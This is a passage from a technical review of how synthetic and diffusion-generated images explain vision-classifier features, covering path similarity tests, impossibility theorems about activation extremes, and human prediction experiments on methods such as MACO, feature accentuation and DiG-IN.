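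A second control is to keep the detector and change the generator. Visible features that appear with only one generator may come from that generator rather than the detector. Agreement between generators is weaker evidence, since generators trained on similar photographs will share biases such as putting skis on snow. Augustin and colleagues used only Stable Diffusion, as did Carnemolla and colleagues. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried LINE with another generator, but they compared scores rather than the contents of the pictures. No published study seems to keep the detector fixed and record which visible features change with the generator.

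Researchers have more often kept the generator the same and changed the classifier. Augustin and colleagues started from a generated picture and searched for a version that raised an adversarially trained classifier's confidence while lowering a standard classifier's. This gave smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, while searching in the opposite direction from the same picture gave richer textures. Since the generator was also the same, the difference must come from the classifiers.

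Similarities between classifiers are less informative. DEXTER reported bias in the baseball player class for all four classifiers tested, which Carnemolla and colleagues take as a sign of bias in the training data. But if Stable Diffusion tends to generate baseball players in the same few settings, the captions and reports would be similar for every classifier. Changing the training data in a known way is a better test. Nguyen and colleagues did this with the school bus photographs, and the generated pictures changed accordingly.

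Running the generator without guidance shows what it draws by default. DiG-IN's comparison with ordinary pictures of water is one example. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) does the same for photographs by adding noise to the original and removing it without the classifier's influence. The paper uses these images as a reference for the diffusion model's performance, but a viewer could also compare them with the guided edits. Changes that appear in both probably come from the generator. This comparison can't detect details that the generator adds to complete something guidance started. If guidance adds pointed ears and the generator then adds whiskers to match, the unguided picture will have neither.

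To test for completed objects, one can remove visible elements one at a time and measure the detector's response again. Carnemolla and colleagues' test of DEXTER's reports instead adds elements, often several at once. For "snorkel", adding "young individuals and sharks" to the prompt raised the score from 41 to 94. The increase may have come from the sharks, the people, or the underwater scene that Stable Diffusion probably drew around them. Removing only the sharks from the finished pictures would show whether the score depends on them. The program that fills the gap may introduce new details, so it would be worth trying several fills and, for comparison, removing an equally large patch of empty water.

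## Does the model process these images as it processes photographs?

A realistic picture may still produce unusual activations inside the classifier. If it does, whatever raises the detector's response in the picture may matter little when the model processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues devised a test for this, and ordinary feature visualisations failed it. Two other groups have since reported images that pass.

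### The path similarity test

Geirhos and colleagues tested class logits because we know what each one should detect, such as cats for the "cat" logit. Photographs of cats share features such as fur and paws, so they should activate some of the same units in the inner layers. A good visualisation of the "cat" logit should activate those units too.

To compare two images, a program runs both through the network, lists the activations that each produces in one layer, and correlates the two lists. Repeating this for every layer gives the path similarity of the two images. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank in its list. The correlation is 1 if the activations are in the same order for both images and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

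Even photographs of different things correlate to some extent, and the amount varies from layer to layer. The researchers therefore put the results on a common scale:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

- s_vis is the average correlation between visualisations of a class and photographs of it.
- s_same is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class.
- s_diff is the average correlation between photographs of different classes.

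Suppose in one layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.40, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.20, and a cat photograph and a cat visualisation at 0.22. The score is (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.40 − 0.20) = 0.1, so in this layer the visualisation is only slightly more similar to a cat photograph than the aeroplane photograph is.

The researchers used Inception-V1, which has 138 layers and sublayers. The largest of these produces 802,816 activations for each image, and a full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years. They therefore chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each, and correlated only a sample of the possible pairs. They made the visualisations with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

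The score was near 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". They would accept a visualisation whose colours and edges differ from those of photographs. But Olah and colleagues describe the middle layers as detecting parts of objects, and a useful picture should resemble the real thing in those layers.

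Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain the visualisations' failure. The researchers checked this by recalculating the two baselines with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still far more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The visualisations may still fail because they are much further from ImageNet photographs than NINCO's pictures are.

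### What a low score can mean

The failure seems real, since *Feature Accentuation* reports that conventional visualisations also did badly in its own version of the test. The cause of the low scores is less clear, because the correlation combines several kinds of difference.

Layout may be one reason for the low score. The 802,816 activations in the largest layer come from 64 channels with 112 × 112 positions each, and the correlation pairs activations from the same channel and position. Suppose a channel that detects ears has only four positions. Its activations are 5, 1, 0, 0 for a dog on the left of the picture and 0, 0, 1, 5 for the same dog on the right. The rank correlation within this channel is −0.89, although the channel responded to the same ear both times. Photographers often put the subject in the middle, while the 2017 method tends to spread copies of a motif over the whole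 image. Averaging each channel over its positions before calculating the correlation would show how much of the low score is due to layout.

The higher scores in the last third of the network are weak evidence that the model processes the visualisations as it processes photographs. The search looks for images that raise the class logit, which is computed from the last layers, so the activations in those layers are likely to resemble those for photographs of the class. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that similar activations in late layers can arise in different ways.

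The correlation also does not reflect differences in overall strength, since it would stay the same if every activation in a layer were ten times as large. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that synthetic images almost always produce activations about ten times as large as natural images do. The researchers tried stopping the search once the activation reached the level of the natural images, but the resulting pictures had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

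### Images that pass

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) modify the search that starts from noise so that its images will pass the test. They adjust pixels instead of waves, penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, and use random transformations tuned for path similarity. They call the resulting images prototypes and compare their activations with the average activations of 100 photographs of the class. The table shows, for 11 classes, in how many layers the prototypes were closer to this average than individual photographs were.

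| Measure of closeness | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute differences | 55 of 67 layers | 150 of 223 layers |
| Rank correlation | 38 of 67 layers | 147 of 224 layers |

The average correlation with the class average was 0.54 for prototypes and 0.50 for photographs of the class. For three example classes on ResNet-18, images from the 2017 method reached only 0.22 to 0.33, while prototypes of the same classes reached 0.53 to 0.61. A search can therefore pass this test starting from noise rather than a photograph. But because Tagade and Rumbelow tuned their method for path similarity, the high score is weaker evidence that the images are good in other ways.

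*Feature Accentuation* reports a larger success. It accentuates all 1,751 correctly classified validation photographs from 50 random classes, each towards its own class, at five values of λ from 0 to 10. It compares images by Pearson correlation, which uses the activations themselves instead of their ranks. When it compares an accentuated image with photographs of its class, it leaves out the photograph the image was made from, since those two would correlate strongly anyway.

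The accentuations correlated with photographs of the class more strongly than those photographs correlated with one another, and the paper calls such images "super-natural". Without a penalty, the accentuations moved away from photographs and towards ordinary feature visualisations. With a strong penalty, scores were very good in the early layers but worse in the later ones, so a moderate λ was best. The choice of penalty layer had only a small effect.

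Much of this result follows from the design. An unedited photograph scores 1 on average by definition, so the search starts from an image that already passes. The penalty keeps the activations in mixed3a, a fairly early layer, close to those of a photograph, and the network computes all its later layers from that one. The search also raises the logit of the correct class, which pushes the last layers towards that class.

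The test also covered only the easiest case. Explaining why InceptionV1 mistook a barber shop for a truck is a more typical use of the method, and accentuating that image towards "truck" might produce activations unlike those of either barber shops or trucks. The test also left out inner neurons. These have no class to supply photographs for comparison, but one could use photographs that strongly excite the neuron instead.

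### Why typical images score high

A simple calculation, which is not taken from any of these papers, shows why a score above 1 should not surprise us. Suppose that the activations in a layer are the sum of two parts. The shared part S is the same for every photograph of the class, and the individual part N is different for each photograph. The parts are independent and vary equally, each with a variance of 1 across the layer. Two photographs then correlate at

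1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

because they have a covariance of 1 and each has a standard deviation of √2. An ideal prototype contains S and nothing else, so its standard deviation is only 1, and it correlates with a photograph at

1 / (1 × √2) ≈ 0.71

The prototype correlates more strongly with every photograph than the photographs do with one another, simply because it has no component specific to a single image to lower the correlation. If two photographs correlate at r, the prototype correlates with each at √r.

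An image can score above 1 and still keep its individual part. If an edit doubles S and leaves N unchanged, the result correlates with another photograph at 2/(√5 × √2) ≈ 0.63. Accentuating a photograph towards its own class probably does something similar. A score above 1 therefore means that the image is more typical of its class than the average photograph. An edit can produce such a score without showing what the logit depends on.

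By the same calculation, if photographs correlate at 0.50 with the average of 100 photographs, a pure S should correlate with that average at about 0.98. Tagade and Rumbelow's prototypes reached 0.54, so they resemble another photograph of the class more than its shared core. This comparison is rough because Tagade and Rumbelow used ranks and averaged over layers, and perhaps no image could produce the average activations in every layer at once.

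### Why passing is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient. In their example, all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A visualisation that shows realistic cows on grass would pass the test, but a viewer would still wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

To extend the calculation to this example, suppose that the cow accounts for a tenth of the variance of S and the meadow for the rest, and that this time the detector responds only to the cow. An image that reproduces only the meadow's activations correlates with the photographs at √0.9/√2 ≈ 0.67, and one that reproduces only the cow's correlates at √0.1/√2 ≈ 0.22. The second image scores lower even though it isolates what the detector responds to, which is the purpose of a visualisation.

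The 2017 images score too low for this to explain, however. If photographs of different classes have nothing in common, the cow alone would still score 0.22/0.5 ≈ 0.45 on the scale from 0 to 1. To score below 0.1, it would have to account for less than 0.5% of what the photographs share. A score near 0 therefore suggests that the 2017 images contain very little of what photographs of the class have in common, at least at the same positions.

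Dataset examples pass the test because they are photographs. They can still mislead, as with the unit whose top examples all show a yellow taxi on a wet street.

An image can also pass such a test but leave out something that strongly affects the classifier. Tagade and Rumbelow stopped maximising the logit in a contest to find trojans, which are hidden triggers that someone has planted in a network. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), they found that maximising it tended to obscure subtler features, such as the triggers, in favour of stronger ones learned from natural images.

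VITAL goes furthest in building natural activations into the search, by adjusting an image until its activations match those of photographs. Görgün and colleagues plotted activations from the second-to-last layer for five breeds of dog. The Fourier method's images gathered at a single point, far from any photograph, while VITAL's fell in the centre of the correct breed's cluster. An image that contains only S should fall there too. DeepInversion's images also fell in the correct clusters, but the researchers found it hard to recognise a dog in them, so natural activations in a late layer are evidently not enough to make an image readable.

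VITAL's images might still score poorly on the path similarity test in the earlier layers, because the test takes into account where in the image an activation occurs and VITAL's matching ignores this.

Correlations can't show which activations the response depends on. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which studies saliency methods, therefore measures how close the activations in each layer stay to those of the unaltered image and uses a separate intervention to test whether the output depends on them. One could test synthetic images in a similar way, by setting the same group of channels to zero for a photograph and for its accentuation and comparing how far the logit falls. If it falls by half for the photograph but hardly at all for the accentuation, the two images produce the logit in different ways, even if their activations correlate well.

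### Images made by diffusion models

Nobody seems to have published path similarity scores for images made with a diffusion model. The nearest evidence is in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026), which compares how hidden neurons activate for real photographs and for Stable Diffusion images. The activations differed in both experiments, one using InceptionV3 and SUN2012 photographs and the other ResNet50V2 and ADE20K photographs. The second experiment tested three of the four hypotheses on 1,370 pairs of images and found differences with both text-guided and structure-guided generation.

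This description involves no search for images that excite a particular neuron, so generated pictures can produce different activations from photographs without such a search. But with 1,370 pairs, a statistical test can detect very small differences, and the results do not place the pictures on the scale from 0 to 1. *FeatInv*'s similarity scores for reconstructed photographs don't place those images on the scale either, because the scores cover only one layer and have no baseline from other photographs of the same class.

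Diffusion images would probably score much higher than the 2017 visualisations, because they show whole objects in ordinary surroundings. But the classifier may ignore much of those surroundings. As with DEXTER, a high score would therefore mean little unless pictures made from the class name alone scored lower.

### What the strongest and weakest inputs leave open

Even an image that the model processes like a photograph shows the detector's response at only one point. Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing a function's two extreme points usually gives very little information about the rest of it. They treat a detector as a function f whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation method gives the user the inputs with the highest and lowest responses, along with both values. The user may then apply any rule to predict f(x) for a new input x.

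A user who always predicts the value halfway between the lowest and highest response, without looking at any pictures, will never be off by more than half the range. The first theorem states that for many kinds of function, no rule can guarantee a smaller error.

The proof uses pairs of functions with the same extremes. For example, two functions of a single input x can both be 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1. The second rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there. The visualisation is the same for both, but at x = 0.5 the first function gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any prediction based on it is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. These functions are flat in places, so their extremes are not unique, but giving the flat parts a tiny slope would make them unique and hardly change the values.

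An example with two inputs, again not taken from the paper, shows that even a weighted sum can cause the problem:

f(x₁, x₂) = a · x₁ + (1 − a) · x₂

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Whatever a is, the lowest response is f(0, 0) = 0 and the highest is f(1, 1) = 1. But f(1, 0) = a, so the response to this input can be anywhere between the lowest and the highest.

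Suppose x₁ measures how clearly a picture shows pointed ears and x₂ measures how clearly it shows whiskers. The best picture shows both and the worst shows neither. The detector responds almost entirely to ears when a = 0.95 and almost entirely to whiskers when a = 0.05, but the best and worst pictures are the same in both cases.

The paper's own example uses functions with extremes at (0, 1) and (1, 0), the same case with the second axis reversed. One step of its proof relies on the claim that a weighted sum with its minimum at (0, 0) can always be recovered exactly. The example above is a counterexample, but the theorem and the table of results do not depend on that claim.

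The table shows what the extremes guarantee for different kinds of function.

| What the user knows about f | Can they predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can they tell whether f(x) is nearer the highest or the lowest response? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its error | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls as the inputs increase | No | No |
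| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It never changes faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

An answer of "no" means that no rule can guarantee success, but a particular prediction may still be right. Knowing that the function is convex might reduce the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter, but no further.

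Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty or similar constraint on the search could make weighted sums predictable. In the example with ears and whiskers, suppose the search may use only inputs with √(x₁² + x₂²) = 1, much as the original method of Erhan and colleagues fixed the length of the image. For a = 0.8, the best input is then about (0.97, 0.24). The two values have the same ratio as the weights, 4 to 1, so a viewer can work out a from the picture. A deep network is not a weighted sum, so this result does not carry over directly to real detectors.

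### How much a worst-case result settles

The theorems show that misleading functions exist, but not how often training produces them, which Geirhos and colleagues call an open problem. They point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. They also show that a model's owner can change its visualisations with little loss of accuracy, from 69.1% to 68.7% in one case.

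The theorems also count errors on any possible input, and most possible inputs look like static. A rule could fail on some of these and still predict the response to every photograph.

Researchers can also run the detector on images other than the extremes. In the example with two inputs, measuring f(1, 0) gives a immediately. The theorem rules out inferring the detector's general behaviour from the pictures without such measurements.

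Showing more pictures is of limited help. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently, even close to those maxima. This limit applies to dataset examples as well as to synthetic images.

Accentuating varied photographs has the advantage of showing the response near each real photograph. How far from a photograph this result applies depends on how quickly the response can change. If all the weights of the linear unit in the second section have a size of 0.01, its response can change by up to about 3.9 for each unit of distance between images. Two photographs that differ by a tenth of the brightness range at every pixel are about 39 units apart, so their responses can differ by up to about 150. This limit is too loose to be useful when responses of interest are around 5.

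Tagade and Rumbelow reply that every method of evaluation has this weakness, since two models can give identical results on a test set and still differ on the next image. They see visualisations as a complement to such measurements. But random test sets have an advantage, because bounds like those of Yan and colleagues limit how wrong the measured accuracy is likely to be. Such bounds don't apply to the images that excite a detector most and least, because those images are not a random sample.

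The theory suggests that simpler detectors should be easier to understand, and Geirhos and colleagues found limited evidence for this in 84 units of Inception-V1. They started from photographs that excited each unit and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from one step of the search to the next. The less the direction changed in the first few steps, the better people had done at telling which images excite the unit (rank correlation −0.36). The relation weakened when the researchers included all 512 steps. A second measure, based on how far the search strayed from a straight line, was unrelated to people's performance (0.02).

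## Do the images help people predict what a feature will respond to?

If a picture has taught someone what a unit responds to, that person should be able to tell which of two new photographs activates the unit more. Researchers can check the answer against the unit's actual activations, so a picture can fail this test. Many studies instead ask people which picture they prefer or how realistic it looks. Those questions have no correct answer, and people can respond to them without learning anything about the network.

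### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* reports two prediction experiments on channels of InceptionV1. In the main version, participants saw reference images that activated a channel strongly and others that activated it very little, and then had to pick which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The references were either synthetic images made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues or photographs from ImageNet. The researchers took the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's activations to give the references the best chance of helping.

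In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and in 92% with real photographs, so the photographs cut the errors by more than half. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic references, and they were very confident in them much more often.

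The second experiment, with 23 people, gave the same ranking. Even when participants saw only one strongly activating reference, they were right 73% of the time with a photograph and 65% with a synthetic image. People who knew about this kind of network did no better than those who didn't. In the first experiment, choosing channels with readable visualisations made no significant difference, so the result isn't due to an unlucky choice of channels.

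These samples are small, but some of the same researchers found the same result when they repeated the task online with a subset of the channels. It is less clear what the result shows about understanding, because people can often choose correctly by overall resemblance. If the references are like the night-time taxi photographs in the first section, a participant will correctly pick the new taxi without knowing which of its properties excites the channel. Real photographs have an advantage in this task because they look more like the photographs people choose between.

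### Covering part of a photograph

Resemblance helps much less when both choices come from the same photograph. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each. In one copy, they covered the 90 × 90 pixel square that lowered the activation most when hidden. In the other, they covered the square that left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If the photograph showed a dog, for example, they needed to know whether the unit responded to the eye, the whole face or something in the background.

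The researchers divided 250 online workers into five groups and showed each group a different kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also did the task with all five kinds. The table gives the share of correct answers, with a margin of two standard errors.

| Reference images | Online workers | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% ± 4 | 69% ± 5 |
| Real photographs | 67% ± 3 | 73% ± 3 |
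| A mixture of both | 67% ± 3 | 68% ± 4 |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% ± 3 | 70% ± 4 |
| None | 60% ± 3 | 62% ± 3 |

Every kind of reference helped the workers a little, and no kind was significantly better than another. Many people had expected synthetic images to help most, because a photograph of a dog's eye nearly always shows the rest of the dog too, whereas activation maximisation should bring out only what excites the unit.

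Even the gain of seven points over no references looks small compared with what simple rules achieve without the reference images or the network. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object gives 63% correct answers, as does always choosing the copy in which the square covers a more uniform area.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how much people's answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of workers who saw synthetic images scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.33 for pairs who saw photographs. Workers who saw photographs agreed more with a program that avoided covering the places where people tend to look (0.40) than with each other. The synthetic images evidently did not give different viewers the same idea of the unit. Some answers in both groups may reflect what stands out in a photograph.

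An accuracy of 67% doesn't measure understanding on an absolute scale. Some pairs were hard because the two squares had similar effects on the activation, and a square fits many features badly. The comparison between groups is still fair, because every group answered questions about the same pairs of photographs.

### Does MACO do better on later networks?

Both experiments tested the 2017 method on a network that was already several years old. In September 2023, Fel and colleagues used the covering task to test MACO on VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, ViT. They recruited 191 people and analysed the answers of 174. One group saw MACO images with the transparency map, one saw them without it, one saw images from the 2017 method, and one saw no images. Everyone answered 57 questions, covering 19 classes in each of the three networks.

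Participants who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw the 2017 images or none. The 2017 images gave no significant improvement over seeing none. Fel and colleagues report that, compared with no images, MACO increased the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer by 0.69 with the transparency map and 0.92 without it. An increase of 0.92 multiplies the odds by about 2.5, which would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to about 79%. An increase of 0.69 would raise it from 60% to about 75%. The difference between the two MACO groups was not significant, so there is no evidence that hiding the unimportant regions helped.

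This is the best evidence so far that changing how the search works can make synthetic images more useful to people. But all the units were class outputs, such as "peacock" or "broccoli". A participant who recognises a peacock in MACO's picture can use common sense to predict that covering the peacock will lower the peacock logit. Telling another group the class name in words would show how much of the gain came from this. The study also had no group that saw real photographs, which had previously matched or beaten synthetic images.

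In a pilot with 42 people, even participants who saw no images were right 83% of the time, because the less harmful square often lay on empty background. Fel and colleagues therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object, which makes their accuracies hard to compare with those from the 2021 study. They also excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance. Some of them had probably misunderstood the question, but the rule would also exclude anyone whom a visualisation had misled badly enough to score that low.

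### What accentuation's experiment can bear

Feature accentuation is meant to explain the response to one photograph, so it needed a different test. *Feature Accentuation* used 50 randomly chosen units in mixed4e, an inner layer of InceptionV1. For each unit, the target was a crop that activated it strongly but was unlike its top dataset example. The researchers chose two more crops that were about equally similar to the target in that layer. One activated the unit strongly and the other didn't activate it at all. Participants had to pick the crop that activated the unit.

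The participants, whom the researchers recruited online, received an accentuation of the target, the top dataset example or no explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers ± standard error | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% ± 5.05 | 17 |
| Dataset example | 55.9% ± 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuation | 58.4% ± 4.98 | 22 |

The paper's appendix lists 298 participants, but its three groups of 98, 97 and 98 add up to 293. The main text reports that participants predicted better on average with accentuations (p = .021, two-sample t-test). It doesn't specify whether the test compared accentuations with dataset examples or with no explanation.

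Neither comparison gives that value if we use the standard errors reported in the table. The difference between accentuations and no explanation is 8.1 points, with a standard error of √(4.98² + 5.05²) ≈ 7.1, which gives a p-value of about .25. Accentuations and dataset examples differ by 2.5 points, which gives a p-value of about .7.

However, the printed standard errors may be wrong. They are exactly what we would get if every participant had answered only one question. For the accentuation group, √(0.584 × 0.416/98) = 0.0498. The experiment had 50 questions and took about five minutes, so each person probably answered many. If everyone answered every question, each group gave nearly 5,000 answers, and the standard errors shrink to about 0.7 points. Accentuation's advantage over no explanation would then be far too large to be due to chance. Its advantage over dataset examples would have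 a p-value of about .01, so the reported test more likely compared accentuation with dataset examples, though only the raw data could confirm this.

The result also might not hold for other units, and more answers from the same people cannot settle this. Participants given no explanation did best, or tied for best, on 17 of the 50 units. Each unit had only one pair of crops, so a few easy or misleading pairs could shift the average by several points.

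The design also favoured accentuation, because it used targets that the dataset example was least suited to explain. Testing such targets is reasonable, since the method was made for them, but a more demanding comparison would use a real image that strongly activates the unit and also resembles the target. An accuracy of 58.4% is low. If people guessed when they didn't know the answer, they knew it in only about 17% of trials. Accentuations probably help a little with unusual photographs, but the present evidence doesn't establish whether they help more than well-chosen real images.

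### Larger models and automatic judges

The percentages in these studies come from people working with particular networks, most of them long superseded. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether better networks are easier to interpret, using the task of choosing between two photographs. They collected more than 130,000 answers about units from nine models and found no benefit from larger models or larger training sets. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

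Fel and colleagues likewise found that people did worst on ViT. Their statistical analysis assumed that the difference between networks was the same for all four groups, including the one that saw no visualisations. So part of the difference may come from ViT's questions being harder to guess, rather than its images being harder to understand.

Experiments on this scale are expensive, so a program that could replace the participants would be useful. But *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* cites an early comparison by Biessmann and Refiano in which quality scores computed without people did not match people's rankings of explanation methods.

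In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the prediction task. They used a model that estimates how similar two images look to people, compares each new photograph with the reference images, and chooses the better match. The resulting interpretability scores correlated well with human results, so they used the method to score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Vision models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units.

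An automatic judge of this kind can find units that are easy or hard to interpret from their examples. But it chooses by resemblance, so it would pick the taxi for the same poor reason a person would. It therefore can't replace people in the covering task, which requires finding the part of the photograph that matters. MACO and VITAL report FID scores and how well other classifiers recognize the images, but these measures are even less informative here because they involve no prediction about a unit.

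### Which picture do people prefer?

Studies of diffusion-based methods have mostly asked people for their opinions. In one study, 30 volunteers compared DiG-IN's class edits with DVCE's. They saw the original photograph, four training images of the target class and both edits, without being told which method had made which. The researchers picked 30 examples at random from those in which both edits had reached a confidence of at least 0.8.

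The volunteers preferred DiG-IN's edit in 59.5% of comparisons and DVCE's in 18.1%, and rated the two equal in 22.5%. They also found DiG-IN's edits more realistic, and more often said that they showed meaningful features of the target class (81.3% against 63.7% for DVCE) and mainly changed the object (89.1% against 73.8%). The lead is large enough that DiG-IN's pictures very probably do look better.

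In a vote like this, people can still prefer the image that is less useful for predicting what the classifier responds to. Suppose a classifier recognises fiddler crabs mostly by the sand. One method turns a photographed lobster into a convincing crab and leaves the sea floor unchanged. Another adds blotchy sand around the lobster but barely changes the animal. Most people would prefer the crab. But someone who had seen the sandy lobster could correctly predict a high crab score for an empty beach, while someone who had seen the crab would probably expect a low one. The sandy lobster, though the better explanation, would even score worse on the third question in the DiG-IN study, which favours edits that leave the background unchanged.

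DEXTER's survey came closer to testing the images against the model. Each of the 100 workers compared 15 generated images, some from DEXTER and some from DiffExplainer, with the highlighted regions of real photographs. They said whether each image resembled the region in shape, colour, texture, material, meaning or context, in several of these ways, or not at all. They chose "not at all" less often for DEXTER, and the overall pattern of answers differed between the two methods (p = .032).

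That p-value is probably too low, because the calculation appears to treat all the answers as independent, and 15 answers from one person are not. A more basic problem is that resemblance is again a weak requirement. If a heatmap covers a dog on a sled, any good picture of a sled dog resembles it, whether the feature responds to the dog, the harness or the snow between its legs. The workers never had to predict how the network would respond to another photograph. The ratings of DEXTER's bias reports, collected in the same survey, have a similar weakness.

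Attractive images can still be informative. MACO's images were more natural than those from the 2017 method, and people also predicted better with them. But how attractive an image is doesn't always match how well it helps people predict, and people's impressions are not a reliable substitute for a test. In the 2020 experiments, participants disagreed greatly about how interpretable the synthetic images seemed, although as a group they answered correctly 82% of the time.

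### What a decisive study would measure

For diffusion-based images, a good study would start with randomly chosen inner neurons, whose names participants can't guess. Participants could look at the optimised pictures for neuron 319, one of the four water neurons from DiG-IN, and then choose which of two real photographs of water activates it more. One photograph would strongly activate neuron 319, and the other would strongly activate neuron 373, another of the four. Recognising water wouldn't help participants choose, so they would need the detail that the search is supposed to add to answer correctly.

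The study should compare people who see the optimised images with three other groups. One should see the neuron's top real photographs, another a short description in words, and the third ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures made from the same starting prompt without optimisation. If the third group predicts as well as the people who see the optimised images, the optimisation gave no benefit beyond the prompt. Accentuations are also worth including because they need no generator.

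Some of the questions should use edited photographs, as in the covering task, and others should use photographs with moderate activations. Most photographs a network processes don't produce extreme activations, and as Geirhos and colleagues prove, it can be that one can infer little about what lies between the extremes from the extremes alone. Participants should also state how confident they are, because a lifelike picture of the wrong thing may do more harm than a blurry one if it makes people confident in wrong answers.

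To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 67% to 72%, such a study would need about 1,300 independent answers from each group. The actual number would be higher because answers from the same person, or about the same neuron, tend to be alike. The study should also cover many neurons, so that the result doesn't depend on a few easy ones.

An online experiment like the one from 2021, which collected more than 12,000 answers, could do all of this. But the published evaluations of DiG-IN and DEXTER don't test whether people can use the pictures to predict a neuron's response to new photographs. The human evidence for these two methods still consists of judgements about realism, resemblance and preference.

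## What have these images revealed, and did the findings hold in independent tests?

A synthesised image only suggests what a detector responds to. If a search for what excites a detector adds sand to a photograph, sand in other photographs may excite it too. The edited photograph can't confirm this, because the search selected it for its high activation. The evidence has to come from something the search didn't make, such as ordinary photographs, a retrained classifier or, when the detector is a model of a brain cell, the cell itself.

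### Sand, dry grass and water

Graffiti often appears on the freight cars in ImageNet's training photographs, and classifiers confidently label pictures of graffiti "freight car" even when no freight car is present. Neuhaus and colleagues call such a spurious feature harmful, meaning that it can make a classifier predict a class when the object is absent.

Augustin and colleagues suspect that sand is harmful in this sense for "fiddler crab", and dry grass for "prairie chicken". However, the crab and the bird stayed in every picture in the neuron counterfactuals described earlier. Those edits show that the surroundings affect the score when the animal is present, but not that they suffice without it, as the definition requires.

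Real photographs partly support these findings. Salient ImageNet's annotators labelled these neurons as spurious after looking at heatmaps on real images, which already gave evidence that the neurons respond to the background. DiG-IN's edits suggested more specifically that this background is sand or dry grass. One way to test this would be to run the classifier on a few hundred photographs of empty beaches and count how many it labels "fiddler crab", but the DiG-IN paper reports no such count.

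The evidence for "great white shark" comes closer to the definition. Here the target was a direction that Neuhaus and colleagues had computed from many neurons at once. Let φ(x) be the activations in the last layer before the logits and w_k the weights that turn them into the logit of class k. Multiplying matching entries gives a list ψ(x) of what each neuron adds to the logit. Principal component analysis, applied to these lists for all training images of the class, finds directions v₁, v₂, … in which the entries tend to vary together. The contribution of direction v_l to the logit is

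α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ((ψ(x) − ψ̄) · v_l)

where ψ̄ is the average list for the class. Suppose there are two neurons and an image exceeds the average by (2, 1). The direction (0.6, 0.8) contributes 1.4 × 2.0 = 2.8, and the direction (0.8, −0.6) contributes 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2. Together they make 3, which is how far the image's logit lies above the class average.

The fireboat edit described earlier, in which changed water led to the prediction "great white shark", raised the first of these contributions. The same search on a picture of an alligator also led to that prediction, although the alligator was still visible. The shark logit was expected to rise somewhat, since the search raised one of its parts, but it is informative that changing the water was enough to make "great white shark" the top prediction. A similar search starting from images of other classes raised a contribution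 for "fireboat" that Neuhaus and colleagues associate with jets of water.

Neuhaus and colleagues had already found these two features by examining the images that activate each direction most, so DiG-IN was testing an existing hypothesis. However, the two studies share authors and DiG-IN used edited pictures, so its test is not an independent replication on photographs.

### Images on which two classifiers disagree

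DiG-IN can also search without a suspicion about any particular feature. Given two classifiers f and g and a class y, it looks for the image x that maximises

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

The search starts from an image that Stable Diffusion generates from the class name, then changes it to increase the difference between the probabilities that the two classifiers give for that class. If both give the starting image a probability of 0.99, the difference is zero, whereas probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a difference of 0.8. The search therefore moves away from typical members of the class, which both classifiers recognise, towards images that only one assigns to the class. A person then has to look at the result and decide which classifier is wrong, if either is.

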